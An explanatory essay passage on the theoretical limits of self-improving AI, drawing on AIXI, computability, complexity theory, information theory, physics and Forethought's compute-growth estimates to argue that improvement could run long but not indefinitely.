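The computation needed rises much faster than the limits, because there are 2^L strings of L bits. A computer a thousand times faster could test programs only about ten bits longer in the same time, which is little more than one character of text. Testing every program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, would require about 10^301 tests, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

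AIXI can be defined in a few lines, so in theory a very simple program with infinite computing power would be as intelligent as anything can be, and speed could replace every other kind of improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that critics can use AIXI to argue that intelligence has a maximum and that minds differ only in their speed and information. But speed can replace other improvements only in a program that already searches all possibilities, which a dog's brain does not do at any speed. With finite computing power, more speed brings such a program closer to AIXI extremely slowly, so nearly all practical progress has to come from methods that avoid testing every possibility.

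One such method, developed by Joel Veness and colleagues in 2011, considers a restricted family of models and samples possible futures instead of calculating all of them. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a language model to predict text can also count as a limited approximation, because predicting well requires finding regularities that compress the data. They think this gives some support, though not conclusive support, to the idea that current methods could go well beyond human level.

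The human level is also not a special point on the measure. In a simple world that rewards an agent for repeating a million random digits it has just seen, a machine with enough memory succeeds where a person fails. So some agents can outscore people, although the measure doesn't show how much this would matter in practice.

### Whether the average matters in our world

The Legg–Hutter measure averages an agent's success over all computable worlds, but people need AI to succeed in this one. If the shortest program for our world had 1,000 bits, success here would contribute at most one part in 10^301 to an agent's score, so an agent could be useless to us and still have almost the highest score possible.

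AIXI's ability to learn partly answers this objection. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces a sequence of zeros and ones, and AIXI's learning method always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2^(−1000) and never loses it, so the method can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. The choice of programming language therefore matters less than it may seem. A different language might make the true program 200 bits longer, which divides its initial weight by about 10^60 but allows only 200 more mistakes.

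The reply works for prediction, where a mistake does little harm, but less well for action, because an agent may be unable to undo its first mistake. AIXI also considers only computable worlds. It isn't computable itself, so none of those worlds contains it, and it can't represent the possibility that an action will damage its own computer. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this and the related problem of worlds that contain other agents like AIXI.

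AIXI is therefore a good guide to how few observations an ideal learner would need, but not to how much a real AI could achieve in a given time.

### Whether all self-improving systems would end up alike

Yampolskiy proposes that self-improving systems would all converge on the same design, a practical variant of AIXI, whatever program they started from. If intelligence has an upper limit, he argues, each system would reach it and then shorten its code to gain speed, until it arrived at the shortest program with that level of ability. He accepts that they would not converge if intelligence had no limit, if several equally short programs were equally good, or if the systems specialised in different environments.

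The inference that short code will be fast is doubtful. AIXI is short but infinitely slow, and a program that stores millions of ready-made answers is fast despite its length. Systems with different amounts of memory, time and energy would probably end up with different trade-offs, even if they approached the same theoretical ideal.

### What logic rules out

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a similar limit on proof.

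These results rule out a method that works in every case, but a method could still succeed in most of the cases that matter. For example, programmers often know that a particular program will stop. Yampolskiy also discusses Rice's theorem, which implies that no test can recognise intelligence in every possible program, but he grants that a program designed for a purpose can avoid this problem. Löb's theorem means that a consistent formal system can't establish that everything it proves is true. This would obstruct an AI that had to prove its successor's reasoning sound, as a Gödel machine might, but not one that relied on tests.

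The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, whom Yampolskiy cites, argues that future machines will be much faster and more reliable at solving the problems people can solve, but will face the same limits of computability. This may be true, but like Deutsch's argument from universality, it concerns what is possible with unlimited time, so it doesn't rule out a gain in quality.

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. By this reasoning, a newborn who will grow up to learn quantum mechanics can already do it. The proof counts anything a system might eventually learn to do as something it can do now, so it rules out all improvement, including the kinds that people and machines plainly achieve.

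He also suggests that a system might become too complex to understand itself, much as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. A complete simulation of itself would fill all its memory. But an AI could study one part at a time, or test a change without predicting all its effects.

### What computational complexity rules out

In computer science, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most experts believe P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Yampolskiy argues that if they are right, some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and better approximations will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence.

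AI recently overturned a stronger belief of this kind. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes every part of it true, where each part has a form like "A or B or not C". With n variables there are 2^n choices. Under the exponential time hypothesis, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method that needs fewer. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's method with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

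The new methods came from better ideas, but they save no time on real problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version still tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. An advance can therefore change the theory of a problem without having any practical effect.

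AI has also confirmed a limit. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a conjecture about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have formulas with many more terms. The minus signs let computers calculate the determinant quickly, and the new theorem shows that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, describes this as a warm-up for proving that P and NP differ. He had lowered his confidence that they differ from 97 to 95 percent after the October result, and raised it to 96 after this one.

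*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that the main question had not been publicly settled as of November 28. It adds that even a proof that P equals NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

If P and NP differ, no mind will have a fast method that solves every case of the hardest problems in NP. Particular cases are often much easier. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points, although trying every order is infeasible even for 1,000. In other cases a nearly perfect answer is good enough. People have found better ways to approximate as well as building faster computers, so Yampolskiy seems wrong to credit only hardware for the progress. Approximation doesn't help with finding an encryption key, because an almost correct key won't decrypt the data.

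### What a program can learn without new information

Matthew Mahoney, whose work Yampolskiy summarises, proved a limit on programs that improve themselves without outside input. If each program in a series writes the next one, anyone who has the first program can reproduce program n by running the series and counting to n. Describing program n therefore requires only the first program and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. A million rounds of improvement can add about 20 bits of information, and a billion rounds about 30. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

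This result about information is sound, but a system can gain a great deal of skill while gaining almost no information. AlphaZero's training used only the rules of a game and random numbers. If the random numbers came from an ordinary generator, which computes them from a single starting number, the training program and that number would be enough to reproduce the final network. By Mahoney's measure, the trained network therefore contains hardly more information than the untrained one, although it takes an enormous amount of computation to get from one to the other. AIXI also combines the highest possible score with a very short description.

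Under the theorem, a closed system can't discover facts that its starting program doesn't imply, as Zenil and colleagues also argued about language models. A system can't get around this limit by approximating, but it can by taking a single measurement, and a real AI doesn't have to work without measurements.

### What physics rules out

Physical limits apply to every computer, however good its program. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. Bremermann's limit restricts how fast a given mass can compute, and the Bekenstein bound restricts how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. Good approximations can reduce how much computing a task needs, but they don't change these limits. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might get below Landauer's minimum.

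The speed of light limits how large a single fast mind can be. A signal needs about a tenth of a billionth of a second to cross a chip three centimetres wide, but at least 0.04 seconds, about 400 million times as long, to cross a computer the size of the Earth. The distant parts of such a machine would have to work mostly on their own, so making it larger would mainly bring the kind of gain that comes from many minds working together. Yampolskiy expects that a system that kept growing would pack its matter as tightly as possible to reduce these delays.

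### Systems that nobody can predict

In some systems, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise extend it by 40. More intelligence can improve the forecast only up to the limit set by the precision of the measurements.

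An AI can often achieve its aim without a detailed forecast. Sometimes an average is enough, and the average temperature of a future summer is easier to predict than the weather on one of its days. A pilot can't predict every gust, but can correct course after each one. Frequent correction requires influence over the system and fast reactions, so speed may be more useful here than deeper understanding. When neither averages nor corrections are enough, as in choosing today which beach will be sunny in three months, a superintelligence would do little better than a person with a table of past weather.

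### How far away the physical limits are

Forethought estimated in 2025 how much effective compute could still grow before physical limits stopped it. The estimates ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 times | Matching the efficiency of human learning, then going well past it |
| Chip technology | 10^6 times | About 100 times with the present type of chip, and the rest by approaching Landauer's limit |
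| Chip production on Earth | 10^5 times | Using the energy that people could capture on Earth |
| Chip production in space | A further 10^9 times | Capturing all the energy the sun gives off |

The software figure assumes that the first AI to match the best humans takes 10^29 operations to train, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in the course of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold gain. The figure also includes a guess, presented as very uncertain, that software could then become about 10 million times as efficient as the brain. The brain shows that its own level of efficiency is possible, but there is no comparable evidence for the further gain.

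Without production in space, the total growth is a factor of 10^23. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, this would take 23 years. Forethought finds it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day. At that rate, the same growth would take 11 weeks, though a process that had to build factories could hardly start that fast.

Forethought also converts these figures into jumps in capability. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a factor of 10^23 would produce roughly eight more. This conversion is the weakest step, because it extends a pattern from a few models across many more orders of magnitude. It also doesn't show whether the later jumps would bring new abilities or cheaper versions of old ones.

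Hardware would achieve very little without good methods. All the growth in chips, including production in space, comes to a factor of 10^20. With that much more computing, the brute-force approximation of AIXI could examine programs about 66 bits longer, or roughly eight characters.

### Indefinite or only long

Yampolskiy describes an argument that intelligence has no upper bound, because a pattern can always involve more variables and so be harder to find. Mathematics does offer endlessly many harder problems. But a machine of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so it could run only finitely many programs, and by any fixed measure at least one of them is the best. Improvement within such a machine has to end. A system that kept spreading through space could keep improving for longer, but because the speed of light limits how fast its parts can communicate,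 it would increasingly be a collection of separate minds.

Self-improvement could therefore continue for a long time, but not indefinitely. Yampolskiy thinks that the upper limits are probably very far away, and that a system approaching them would look superintelligent to us. None of the limits from logic, complexity, information or physics is at the human level. A self-improving AI could still level off well before reaching these limits, as in several of the growth models, if it ran out of better methods or of reliable ways to recognise them.
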